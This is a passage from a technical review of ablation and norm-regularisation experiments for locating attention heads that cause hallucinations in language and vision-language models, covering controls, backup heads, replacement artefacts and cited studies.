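Ablating any head disturbs the model, so Huang compared the five selected heads with two kinds of control: 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 sets of unselected heads drawn from the same layers in the same numbers. Matching the layers mattered because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance passes through almost the whole network.

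| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability, held-out copying examples |
|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads | 0.029 |
| Heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

A fall of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the control sets produced a fall that large, so p = 0.001 for each comparison, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

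This is good evidence that the effect is real, but the controls were easy to beat. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974), so heads selected for having the largest effects in one half were almost bound to beat the others in the other half. The comparison would be a harder test if researchers selected heads for a different reason, such as how well their attention predicts hallucinations, because those heads might easily do no better than their neighbours.

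Beating the controls also doesn't show that the heads matter more for copying than for other tasks. Huang tested this by subtracting the heads' effect on addition from their effect on copying. Ablation lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27, two-thirds of its effect on copying, which left a difference of 0.139. Random heads produced a difference at least that large about 8% of the time (p = 0.078). Huang had committed to a single larger run, with 500 examples per task instead of 200, and in that run the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 (p = 0.001).

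Ablating the GPT-2 heads therefore has a larger effect than ablating comparable heads, but Huang's data don't support the claim that these heads contribute specifically to copying. The evidence for the DistilGPT2 heads comes closer to supporting that claim. However, addition is an awkward comparison task because neither model could do it, so a lower probability for the correct sum doesn't necessarily mean that ablation destroyed any ability. A task the model performs moderately well would give clearer evidence.

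Other models show a similar lack of specificity to GPT-2. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that five models relied on for each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For most tasks, zeroing these components on held-out questions hurt performance more than zeroing a random set with the same number of each type. But zeroing a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's components. The gap was 5.4 points with a second method of selecting components.

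Feed-forward blocks may account for much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were feed-forward blocks and three were heads, so the result may not hold for sets of heads alone. Still, the experiment shows that a random control can make components look specific to one task when almost every task depends on them. A study of hallucination heads therefore also needs to measure the effect of ablation on unrelated tasks.

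### Redundant heads and null results

A null result can mislead when a model has more than one way to produce an answer. Suppose the right answer is "Paris" and the stream starts at (1, 2). A first head writes (3, 0), and a backup head in a later layer writes (3, 0) only if the first head has written nothing. Ablating the first head still leaves the stream at (4, 2), even though that head normally writes the (3, 0).

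| Heads removed | First head writes | Backup head writes | Stream afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) | Paris leads by 2 |
| First | removed | (3, 0) | (4, 2) | Paris leads by 2 |
| Backup | (3, 0) | removed | (4, 2) | Paris leads by 2 |
| Both | removed | removed | (1, 2) | Rome leads by 1 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so even a graded measure would show no effect. Removing both shifts the result by 3 and makes the model's answer wrong.

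Wang and colleagues found backup heads for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these backups compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing all three name movers lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

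Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. This eliminated a further 0.57 of the lead. If the backups had been unable to respond, removing the name movers would therefore have eliminated about 0.85 of the lead. Their response offset about two-thirds of that loss.

A dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from an irrelevant head by single ablations. Both change nothing when removed from the intact model, and Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements of the intact model can fail to separate them too. Their solution is to measure each head twice:

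growth = (effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

The score is zero for an irrelevant head and positive for a backup. On GPT-2 Small, it identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at a similar depth, which did similar damage. The AUROC then fell to about 0.40, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

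The method works only if researchers already suspect some main heads, because they have to remove those first. It also worked less well beyond this well-studied circuit. The growth score agreed with directly measured compensation in eleven of twelve tests on four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

Compensation can also come from heads that do a different job from the ablated ones. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the name task to two heads that normally suppress a name the model is about to write. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads suppress the name less, which restores part of its lost lead. Searching only for heads that can copy the name would miss much of the compensation here.

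The effect extends beyond one task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when individual heads in Pythia-1B were resample-ablated over a million tokens of ordinary text, the model showed some compensation for many heads in the later layers. The compensation was incomplete, which is why ablating a single head often still has a measurable effect. A null result is strong evidence against a head's causal role only if researchers have also ablated the head together with its likely substitutes.

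### Damage from the replacement itself

Ablation removes the information a head would have passed on and puts something else in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the resulting harms deletion and spoofing. Suppose a head copies dates from documents, and resample ablation replaces its output with one from a document about 1912. If the model then writes "1912", the hallucinated date came from the ablation. The experiment shows that later layers use the head's output, but not that this head fails when the model hallucinates on its own.

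The replacement can also contradict what other heads have copied, so later layers receive a combination that never arose in training. Zero ablation carries a similar risk. Huang acknowledges that the unfamiliar zero could account for part of the effect on copying, but did not repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation.

Li and Janson estimated how much damage comes from the replacement by searching for the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least. Any constant removes all the head's information about the prompt, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing. They tested attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Small on the same name task. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation.

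Most of the damage that the usual methods attribute to losing a component was therefore avoidable. These figures come from one simple task in one small model, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But replacing a suspected hallucination head's output with the best constant would be a demanding test, because that constant is chosen to preserve the model's original predictions, including its hallucinations. If the hallucinations disappeared anyway, a badly chosen replacement would be an unlikely cause.

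General damage can even look like a cure, since a model that answers fewer questions has fewer chances to hallucinate.

### Heads that predict a correct rule but hinder it

Ablation can also show that a head works against the behaviour it predicts. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up in the right order. They then tested the models on strings such as "())(", which only the counting rule accepts.

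Some heads' attention patterns tracked the nesting of brackets. Violation-detecting heads attended to positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string also ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a head that tracked nesting on familiar strings rejected most of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires.

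Li and colleagues then forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as one would expect. Models with sign-matching heads became better at it, even though the two kinds of head predicted about equally well whether a model followed the rule. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern. All these edits change where a head reads but don't remove its output, so they test the effect of the attention pattern and not of removing the head entirely.

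The sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to track nesting, or they may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. If they are a by-product, learning the nesting rule is a common cause, as described earlier, of both the heads and the correct answers. The heads' presence would then predict correct answers even though the heads make those answers slightly less likely.

The reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their attention on the test strings, but not when they classified them by their attention on familiar strings. In the second case, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy on the test strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the test strings.

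The reversal did not recur in a second experiment, in which 79 models turned English statements into questions. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which models would move the right word, but ablating them changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the bracket result as proof only that such reversals can happen. The correlation was also across models, whereas a hallucination detector compares answers from a single model. Still, in the bracket experiment, assuming that a head must support whatever it predicts would have led an engineer to keep the sign-matching attention that was hurting the models' performance.

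The bracket experiment gives another reason to be cautious about null results. Flattening attention had large effects on the test strings but lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Trying the ablation only on familiar strings would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Similarly, a head could seem unimportant on questions a model usually gets right but still affect its answers about obscure people, so the held-out set has to include the kinds of question on which the model hallucinates.

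## What head ablation has found about hallucinations

The most complete head-ablation experiments on hallucination use vision-language models, where invented objects are easy to spot by checking the picture's labels. The most informative experiment uses questions with a false premise, such as "What colour is the dog?" when the picture contains only a cat.

### Questions with a false premise

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMMC, a benchmark of questions that contradict an image. Each question has a neutral version about the same image. For each false-premise question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that fitted the premise:

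L = log P(false answer) − log P(true answer)

They then copied one head's output from the neutral run into the false-premise run. The head's score is the resulting fall in L, averaged over 256 training examples:

score = L(false-premise run) − L(same run with the head's neutral output)

Suppose the model gives the false answer a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.2, so that L is log 3, or 1.10. If replacing a head's normal output with its neutral one changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.25, L falls to log 2, or 0.69, and the head's score is the difference, 0.41. A positive score means that the head's normal output was pushing the model towards the false answer. Jiang and colleagues call such heads "hallucination-driving" and those with negative scores "hallucination-resisting".

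They describe this as path patching but don't mention holding the other heads fixed. Without that step, the method is ordinary activation patching, and a head's score includes its effects through later heads.

In all five models, the driving scores added up to more than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The resisting influence was more concentrated, with the five strongest resisting heads supplying 27.2% of it. The five strongest driving heads supplied 14.0% of the driving influence.

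These scores depend on the probabilities of two single words. To see whether the heads also affect complete answers, Jiang and colleagues set head outputs to zero while the models answered 500 held-out questions. They ablated the driving heads, the resisting heads, 30 heads of each kind, or as many random heads as there were driving heads, and compared these conditions with no ablation.

Ablating the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, and ablating the resisting heads raised it. Ablating both kinds gave a rate in between, often close to the original rate or above it. Ablating random heads changed the rate little, averaged over five draws.

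Jiang and colleagues also tested the driving heads on false premises about an object's attributes, on false premises about relations between objects, and on SCI-SemanticConflict, a separate benchmark in which the text substitutes one object for another. They chose the heads using only questions about absent objects. These are the hallucination rates, in per cent, before and after ablation:

| Model | Heads zeroed | Absent object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
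|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30 | 28.83 → 22.50 | 55.35 → 48.43 | 56.87 → 47.44 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 30.51 → 25.93 | 55.66 → 44.34 | 58.76 → 55.52 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 50 | 44.39 → 22.43 | 65.41 → 33.02 | 67.65 → 47.71 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3 | 47 | 69.03 → 42.87 | 84.91 → 59.12 | 80.32 → 62.26 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA | 64 | 86.35 → 66.13 | 94.34 → 77.36 | 92.45 → 79.51 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

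(The rates for absent objects can't come from the 500 questions, because each would then be a multiple of 0.2%. They fit a test set of 1,311.)

Ablation lowered the hallucination rate in all 20 comparisons, so the driving heads aren't specific to one type of question. But most hallucinations remained in most cases, so these heads are a contributing cause, and in LLaVA a fairly small one.

Ablating both kinds of head together helps rule out general damage as the reason the hallucination rate fell when only driving heads were removed. In the two Qwen models, the combined condition removed as many driving heads as the driving-only condition, plus 30 resisting heads. If damage alone had lowered the rate, removing more heads should have lowered it further, but it rose. The comparison is less clean for the other three models, where the driving-only condition removed 47 to 64 driving heads and the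 combined condition removed only 30.

The random control is weaker because Jiang and colleagues drew the random heads from the whole network, whereas the driving heads sit mostly in the middle and later layers. Random heads also include many that do very little. Using unselected heads from the same layers, as in Huang's audit, would have been a harder test.

A language model labelled an answer a hallucination if it followed the false premise, whether or not the answer was otherwise correct, so an ablated model that named a third, equally wrong object would have counted as improved. Jiang and colleagues also don't report how accurately the models answer ordinary questions after their driving heads are permanently removed. They chose zero ablation because replacing the heads' outputs with averages made the models' writing unstable, which suggests that removing these heads can affect more than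 how the models respond to false premises.

### Ablation only when a conflict is detected

The side effects are easier to see in MACI, a method that Jiang and colleagues built from these results. Just before the model answers, a linear probe uses the average output of 40 resisting heads to estimate whether the question contradicts the image. MACI zeroes the driving heads only if the estimate passes a threshold.

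The probe detects false premises about absent objects with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. The table shows the effect on hallucinations and on accuracy for the neutral versions of the same questions:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.83% → 24.10% | 78.18% → 77.73% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.51% → 26.39% | 74.68% → 74.60% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.39% → 26.24% | 71.85% → 69.95% |
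| InternVL3 | 69.03% → 46.83% | 73.46% → 68.80% |
| LLaVA | 86.35% → 67.58% | 63.39% → 56.90% |

MACI keeps between 75% and 93% of the reduction that permanent ablation achieves. Its modest accuracy losses understate how much ablation harms accuracy on neutral questions, because MACI ablates heads on those questions only when the probe raises a false alarm. InternVL3 answered about 61 fewer of the 1,311 neutral questions correctly. If the probe wrongly flagged 15% of them, or about 197, ablation caused a net loss of correct answers on 31% of the flagged questions. The paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

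The measured loss of accuracy also depends on which model judges the answers. LLaVA's accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, but by only 1.5 with Llama-3.3-70B. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, losing 0.1 points with DeepSeek and 2.2 with Llama. The reduction in hallucinations was similar under both judges, so it is better established than the loss of accuracy.

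The judge's rating of overall answer quality, on a scale from 0 to 4, stayed at 2.94 for Qwen3-VL and fell slightly for the other four models. The paper leaves unclear whether this rating covers the false-premise questions. If it does, many of the answers that stopped following the premise can't have become much better.

### Miscounting on request

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of counting errors, provides clearer evidence that ablation can restore the right answer. The researchers first asked each model to count the objects in pictures and kept only the pictures it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe more objects than were there, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. The models often went along with the wrong number, especially when a picture contained more than four objects.

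The researchers ablated each head by replacing its output at every position with its average over all positions in the same prompt. This removes the differences between tokens but, unlike averaging over a reference set of prompts, keeps anything the head outputs at every position in that prompt. They ranked heads by how often ablation switched the answer from the requested number to the true one, then ablated the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in the other two models.

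As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers, a better match than Jiang and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of answers to misleading prompts:

| Model | Answer | No ablation | Random heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | Requested number | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | True number | 45.7 | 48.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | Requested number | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 |
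| Qwen2-VL | True number | 37.7 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | Requested number | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 |
| Janus-Pro | True number | 30.5 | 34.0 | 70.9 |

The rise in true answers is strong evidence that the heads had been helping to override what the model could see, because general damage would not make a model count correctly. But true answers rose by less than false ones fell. In Qwen2-VL, the share of answers giving the requested number fell by 53 percentage points, while the share giving the true number rose by only 33, so the other 20 points must have gone to other numbers or to answers with no number.

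The side effects were small. Accuracy on the plain counting question rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point in the other models. Scores on POPE's yes-or-no questions stayed the same or rose by one point. On MM-Vet, a broader test of vision-language skills, the largest change was a fall from 46.5 to 44.8 in Janus-Pro. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to repeat a sentence that was true of the image. Only Qwen2-VL got worse, falling from 100% to 96%, so at least some copying from the prompt doesn't need these heads.

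The researchers appear to have chosen and tested the heads on the same counting pictures, which may exaggerate the effect. But they also tested the same heads on a new task, in which the prompt named the wrong colour for an object. Ablation cut the share of answers that accepted the wrong colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL, and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Some of this reduction came from answers that mentioned no colour, which made up between 10% and 16% of answers after ablation.

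How the heads produce the error is less certain. Many of them, including the highest-ranked head in each model, are in the first layer. Ablating a first-layer head may simply stop the model from reading the number in the prompt properly, leaving it with only the image. This would produce the same result as removing a head that normally resolves conflicts between text and image. The colour results make a problem specific to digits unlikely, but they don't rule out a more general effect on reading the prompt. Asking the ablated models to repeat a number without an image would help to separate the two explanations.

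The number of heads ablated also matters a lot. In Qwen2-VL, ablating the top three heads changed 67% of the wrong answers to the true count, but ablating the top ten changed only 3%. The researchers think ablating the extra heads interferes with the model's ability to generate text at all. If they had checked only whether the requested number disappeared, they might have mistaken this failure for a reduction in hallucinations.

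### Invented objects in captions

In both experiments so far, the user supplies the false information, but a model can also introduce it, for example by mentioning a fork that isn't there when it captions a photograph. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible for such errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using captions of 1,500 photographs.

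The researchers first ablated whole components. On average, zeroing one layer's attention lowered the probability of invented words about 3.5 times as much as zeroing one feed-forward block. They conclude that attention contributes more to hallucination, but this comparison can't show that, because zeroing a layer's attention may lower the probability of every word, including true ones.

For individual heads, they corrected for this by subtracting the effect on real objects:

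contrastive score = (fall in probability of invented objects) − (fall in probability of real objects)

If zeroing a head lowers the probability of invented objects by 0.010 and of real ones by 0.008, its contrastive score is only 0.002, because most of its effect isn't specific to hallucination. Yang and colleagues reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 51.8% to 29.6% by intervening on the 20 heads with the highest contrastive scores. Choosing 20 heads by their effect on invented objects alone reduced it only to 41.8%.

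Yang and colleagues ablated the 20 heads only partially. Whenever a head put more than 0.4 of its attention on text, they set its weights on the text to zero and left its other weights unchanged. These heads gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, so each edit typically removed about five-sixths of a head's combined attention to the two, which came close to removing the head. Raising the heads' attention to the image by a factor of up to 3.5 had no effect.

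Reducing text attention in random heads helped much less. Human ratings of caption quality fell slightly, from 3.99 to 3.85 out of 5, while the rating for avoiding hallucinations rose from 3.25 to 3.87. The benefit was smaller in other models. In MiniGPT-4, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 40.6% to 35.2%, and in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA it fell from 23.2% to 20.4%.

Two other groups have since rerun the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a fall from 51.8% to 35.2%, and *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported a fall from 52.2% to 33.2%. Three groups have therefore found similar reductions with different limits on caption length, which is better evidence than most results in this field have.

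The groups disagree about the side effects. Yang and colleagues report that their method raised LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 31.4 to 34.3, but when Sun and colleagues reran it, the score fell from 27.6 to 23.5. Sun and colleagues used an intervention threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.4, which should have made the edit less frequent. Their unmodified model also scored lower, so the test conditions must have differed in other ways. The discrepancy is unexplained, so the method may not be harmless.

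#### Rescaling attention after erasing heads

Sun and colleagues selected heads in a similar way, by erasing them one at a time and measuring the change in the probability of hallucinated words. The 20 most sensitive heads gave text 5.1 times as much attention as the image, compared with 2.4 times for the average head and 1.5 times for the 20 least sensitive. As in Yang and colleagues' study, the sensitive heads' attention patterns closely resembled those of Vicuna, the text-only model from which LLaVA was built. Both groups suspect that these heads retained the text-only model's tendency to predict words from other words.

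Sun and colleagues used erasure only to find the sensitive heads. To reduce hallucinations, they multiplied these heads' attention to text by 0.1 and their attention to the image by 3.5 whenever the text received too much attention. In LLaVA-1.5, this step alone lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 51.8% to 32.1%. A second step, which made attention more even, lowered it to 28.8%. The MM-Vet score rose from 27.6 to 32.0.

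The first step changes the size of a head's output as well as where the head attends, because the published formula doesn't rescale the new weights to add up to 1. A head with 0.8 of its attention on text and 0.2 on the image ends up with weights of 0.08 and 0.70, a total of 0.78. A head that splits its attention evenly ends up with 0.05 and 1.75, a total of 1.80, and the norm of its output may become much larger. Some of the benefit could therefore come from changes in the norm of the heads' outputs. A fair test would compare this edit with one that keeps the norm fixed.

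#### Different heads for different questions

Qian and colleagues added each head's output to the residual stream at its layer, converted the result directly into word probabilities, and checked whether the head favoured right or wrong words. This is quicker than erasing heads one by one, but it misses any effect a head has through later layers. They also selected heads that attend to the correct part of the image when an object is present and attend little to the image when the object is absent.

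They then zeroed the heads that favoured wrong words and doubled the outputs of the heads they considered helpful. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 26.6%. Accuracy on the three versions of POPE rose by about two points.

Ablation contributed little to the POPE gains. When Qian and colleagues kept the helpful heads doubled but reduced the harmful heads to 80% of their normal strength instead of zeroing them, accuracy was only 0.4 to 0.8 points lower. On a test of 3,000 questions with randomly sampled answers, differences that small could easily be noise.

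The researchers also found that a head's effect depends on the form of the question. They ranked heads by their effect on right and wrong words, and the rankings for two sets of yes-or-no questions about different photographs had a correlation of 0.84. When they kept the photographs but changed the questions to multiple choice, the correlation with the yes-or-no ranking was only 0.12. In Qwen-VL-Chat, the yes-or-no and captioning rankings had a correlation of −0.01.

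The route visual information takes also changes with the task. When Qian and colleagues stopped LLaVA's answer tokens from attending to the image, accuracy on POPE fell by only one or two points, but it fell to around 50%, which is chance, when they did the same to the question's tokens. For captions, blocking attention from the answer to the image mattered far more, and invented objects rose from 14.6% to 32.4% of all objects mentioned.

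A model is therefore unlikely to have a single set of "hallucination heads". The transfer that Jiang and colleagues found is consistent with this, because their tests all involved false premises in the text. Their driving heads may carry the user's claims forward, which would matter for any question containing a false claim but not for a caption that starts from a neutral request.

### Ablation in text-only models

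The best-known ablation experiments on text-only models, from 2024, test the causes of hallucinations less directly. *Look Within, Why LLMs Hallucinate* disabled attention in whole layers of several open models and compared their scores on hallucination benchmarks. Disabling certain layers near the beginning or end of a model reduced hallucinations. But each layer contains dozens of heads, so the result doesn't identify which heads mattered. Testing many layers and reporting the ones that helped also makes chance findings more likely.

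*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that ablation can produce hallucinations. The researchers hid a sentence in a long document and asked models about it. Fewer than 5% of attention heads regularly attended to a word in that sentence just as a model copied it out. Masking these "retrieval heads" made models miss the sentence and invent an answer, whereas masking the same number of other heads did not.

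A failure of the retrieval heads is therefore enough to cause a hallucination about a document. But it is doubtful that these heads usually fail in ordinary hallucinations, because *ReDeEP* found that models often attend to the right passage before giving a wrong answer.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) dealt with prompts that contradict what a model has learned. The researchers used path patching to find "memory heads", which support the learned answer, and "context heads", which support the answer in the prompt. Pruning either group made the model rely more on the source that the other group supports.

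The heads control whether the model answers from memory or from the document, and either source can be wrong. Whether pruning the memory heads reduces hallucinations therefore depends on what the user wants. In the earlier example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, pruning them might change the answer from "Paris" to "Mars", which would be right if the user asked what the document says and wrong if the user asked where the Games took place.

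### Heads that a detector would choose

None of these studies ablated heads selected by a hallucination detector. The vision-language studies mostly chose heads by changing or removing them and measuring the effect on the answer. Among the text-only studies, the closest case is the retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues chose by their attention, but that attention indicates successful copying rather than error.

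Qian and colleagues studied heads whose attention to the image distinguishes real objects from absent ones, a signal that a detector could also use. They doubled these heads instead of ablating them, and doubling them alone raised POPE accuracy by about one point. This suggests that strengthening the heads may help slightly, but it doesn't show that hallucinations occur because the heads normally fail.

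MACI shows how badly a detector could mislead someone looking for heads to remove. Its probe reads the resisting heads, and their outputs identify false premises very well. An engineer might conclude that these heads are part of the problem. Removing them makes the models hallucinate more. Driving heads can also identify false premises, about as well in some models, so the quality of the signal doesn't reveal which way a head pushes the answer. (The probe detects misleading questions and not hallucinated answers, but a detector trained on answers could run into the same difficulty.)

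A head's attention pattern does not reliably show whether it causes hallucinations. Yang and colleagues found a head in LLaVA's last layer that attends heavily to text, as their hallucination heads do, but has no particular influence on hallucination. They call heavy text attention "a symptom of hallucination heads, not a criterion to identify them". In the counting study, the Janus-Pro head whose removal corrected the most answers attends almost entirely to the image, so a search for heads that neglect the image would have missed it.

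To find out whether the heads a detector selects cause errors, someone would have to ablate those heads (for example, the ones van Dijk's probe selected for TriviaQA) while the model answers new questions.

### From conflicts to wrong recall

When a question contradicts an image, the model usually has access to the right answer. To ensure this, the counting study used only images whose objects the model could count. After the heads that carry the false number are removed, the model can still get the true number from the image. A document can also supply the right answer if the model has processed the relevant passage but answers from what it learned in training instead.

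A model that gets a footballer's birthplace wrong from memory has no such second source. Suppose it gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.5 and the correct "Hull" 0.01, with the rest spread over other towns. If ablating a head removes most of the support for "Leeds", the model will probably name another wrong town. The ablation would show that the head supported a particular error, but the hallucination rate would hardly change unless the model also abstained more often.

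The results should carry over better to facts that the model has stored but fails to produce. If it answers "Hull" when someone rephrases the question, the right answer is available to it, much as the true count is available in a picture. A head that promotes "Leeds" under one phrasing could then be a cause of the error, and ablating it could allow the model to answer correctly. A test on such questions would be the closest equivalent of the counting experiment for factual recall.

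There is some direct evidence that the two kinds of error depend on different heads. Wu and colleagues found that masking retrieval heads did much less harm when models answered from their own knowledge than when they had to find the answer in a document. Qian and colleagues found low correlations between question formats, which makes it even less safe to assume that a head that drives one kind of hallucination will drive another.

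## Regularising attention-output norms as a causal test

Ablation removes a head's entire output, whereas norm regularisation keeps the head and changes the size of its output. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the norms of selected heads' outputs towards a target. If a model's hallucinations coincide with unusually large output norms, and training it to produce smaller ones makes it hallucinate less, the norm would appear to be a cause.

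No published study appears to have trained a model towards a target attention-output norm and then measured its hallucinations. Norm Voting uses head norms to choose among finished answers, and other researchers have rescaled head outputs or corrected attention patterns. A norm-training experiment would be fairly easy to run but hard to interpret, so it is worth working out in advance what each result would mean.

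### The penalty and its gradient

The training loss would be

L = L_task + (λ / N) Σₕᵢ (‖oₕᵢ‖ − nₕ)²

L_task is the ordinary loss, which is low when the model gives the training text a high probability. The output of head h at position i is oₕᵢ, its norm is ‖oₕᵢ‖, and nₕ is the target norm for that head. The sum covers the chosen heads and positions, N is the number of terms in it, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to L_task.

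An obvious target is the head's average norm on correct answers. If a head's norm averages 2 on correct answers and 3 on hallucinated ones, the target would be 2, and outputs of norm 1 and norm 3 would each add λ/N to the loss. This two-sided penalty may do harm if the head normally produces a large output when the document contains a date and a small one when it doesn't. A one-sided penalty, which applies only above the target, avoids increasing the norms of the small outputs. A target of 0 would turn the penalty into a gradual form of ablation.

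Researchers should use separate data to choose which heads to penalise, for example by how well their output norms predict hallucinations. They should then train a control model with the same penalty on unselected heads from the same layers, setting targets that reduce those heads' output norms by the same proportion. The penalty should apply to each head's output separately, because training could lower a penalty on the layer's sum by making large outputs partly cancel instead of shrinking them.

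Where the penalty is applied matters because training texts usually contain correct answers. Once the model has read the first word of a correct answer, its head outputs are no longer those of a model about to make a mistake. Applying the penalty at the last position of the prompt avoids this problem, since the model reads the same prompt whatever it writes next. For errors deep inside a long answer, researchers would need to apply the penalty just before each error in text the model wrote itself.

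For a single head output, the gradient of the squared distance is

2(‖o‖ − n) · o / ‖o‖

This vector is parallel to the head output. Head A's output is (3, 1), with a norm of 3.16. If the target is half that, 1.58, the gradient is (3, 1), and a small step against it might take the output to (2.7, 0.9), which is shorter but points in the same direction. If the norm is below the target, the gradient changes sign and the step lengthens the output.

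But training can change the output only by adjusting parameters. The gradient passes back to the projection matrix, the values, the queries and keys that set the attention weights, and every earlier layer, and changes to any of these can shorten the output. Shrinking the projection matrix uniformly would keep the output's direction. Moving attention to a token with a short projected value, like the separator markers that Kobayashi and colleagues studied in BERT, would shorten the output by discarding information. Evening out head A's attention weights would also shorten its output, but it would make the model switch from "Paris" to "Rome", as in the earlier example of attention editing. A penalty on length alone can therefore change which tokens a head attends to and which answer it supports.

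### Why a lower hallucination rate would be ambiguous

Fine-tuning on questions and answers can change the hallucination rate even without a penalty, so the experiment needs a comparison model trained on the same data with λ set to 0. Suppose the rate starts at 35% and falls to 30% in the comparison model, 29% with the penalty on control heads, and 25% with the penalty on the selected heads. Only 4 points of that last 10-point drop are then specific to the selected heads.

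Even those 4 points might not come from the norm. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a training penalty can reveal about the quantity it targets. The training aimed to make models give the same answer to a question whether or not the user suggested a wrong one. Three versions penalised differences between the prompts with and without the suggestion, one in attention weights, one in feed-forward activations and one in the residual stream.

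Training with any one of these penalties also reduced the other two. Before training, a wrong suggestion made Gemma-3-4B 43.6 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer on held-out questions. After training, the increase was 0.9 points with the attention penalty, 2.1 with the residual-stream penalty and 10.4 with the feed-forward penalty. The residual-stream penalty worked almost as well as the attention penalty without penalising attention. If Gautam and colleagues had tested only the attention penalty, their result would have looked like strong evidence that attention weights caused the error.

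Activation patching could narrow down what training changed. When Gautam and colleagues copied the residual stream at layer 26 from a trained model into the original one, they recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on prompts where only the trained model had answered correctly. The stream at that depth contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so the result doesn't show which component was responsible. After norm regularisation, a researcher could copy only the selected heads' outputs into the original model. If the hallucinations persisted, the improvement must have come mostly from elsewhere.

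#### Normalisation can cancel a change in norm

Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each component reads it, and again before converting it into scores for words. In the usual form, the model divides the stream r by the root mean square of its D entries:

r̂ = r / √((r₁² + … + r_D²) / D)

(Models also multiply each entry by a learned constant, which doesn't affect the argument.) If every entry of r shrinks by the same factor, so does the divisor, and r̂ stays the same. Halving every head output, every feed-forward output and the initial token vectors would therefore halve their norms without changing the model's text.

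A penalty on a few heads wouldn't push the whole model this way, but some general shrinkage could still account for part of the measured change. Researchers should therefore report each head's norm both as an absolute size and as a fraction of the residual stream's norm. Google's Gemma 2 models also normalise a layer's summed head outputs before adding them to the stream, so shrinking every head in the layer equally would have no effect.

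#### Other components can take over

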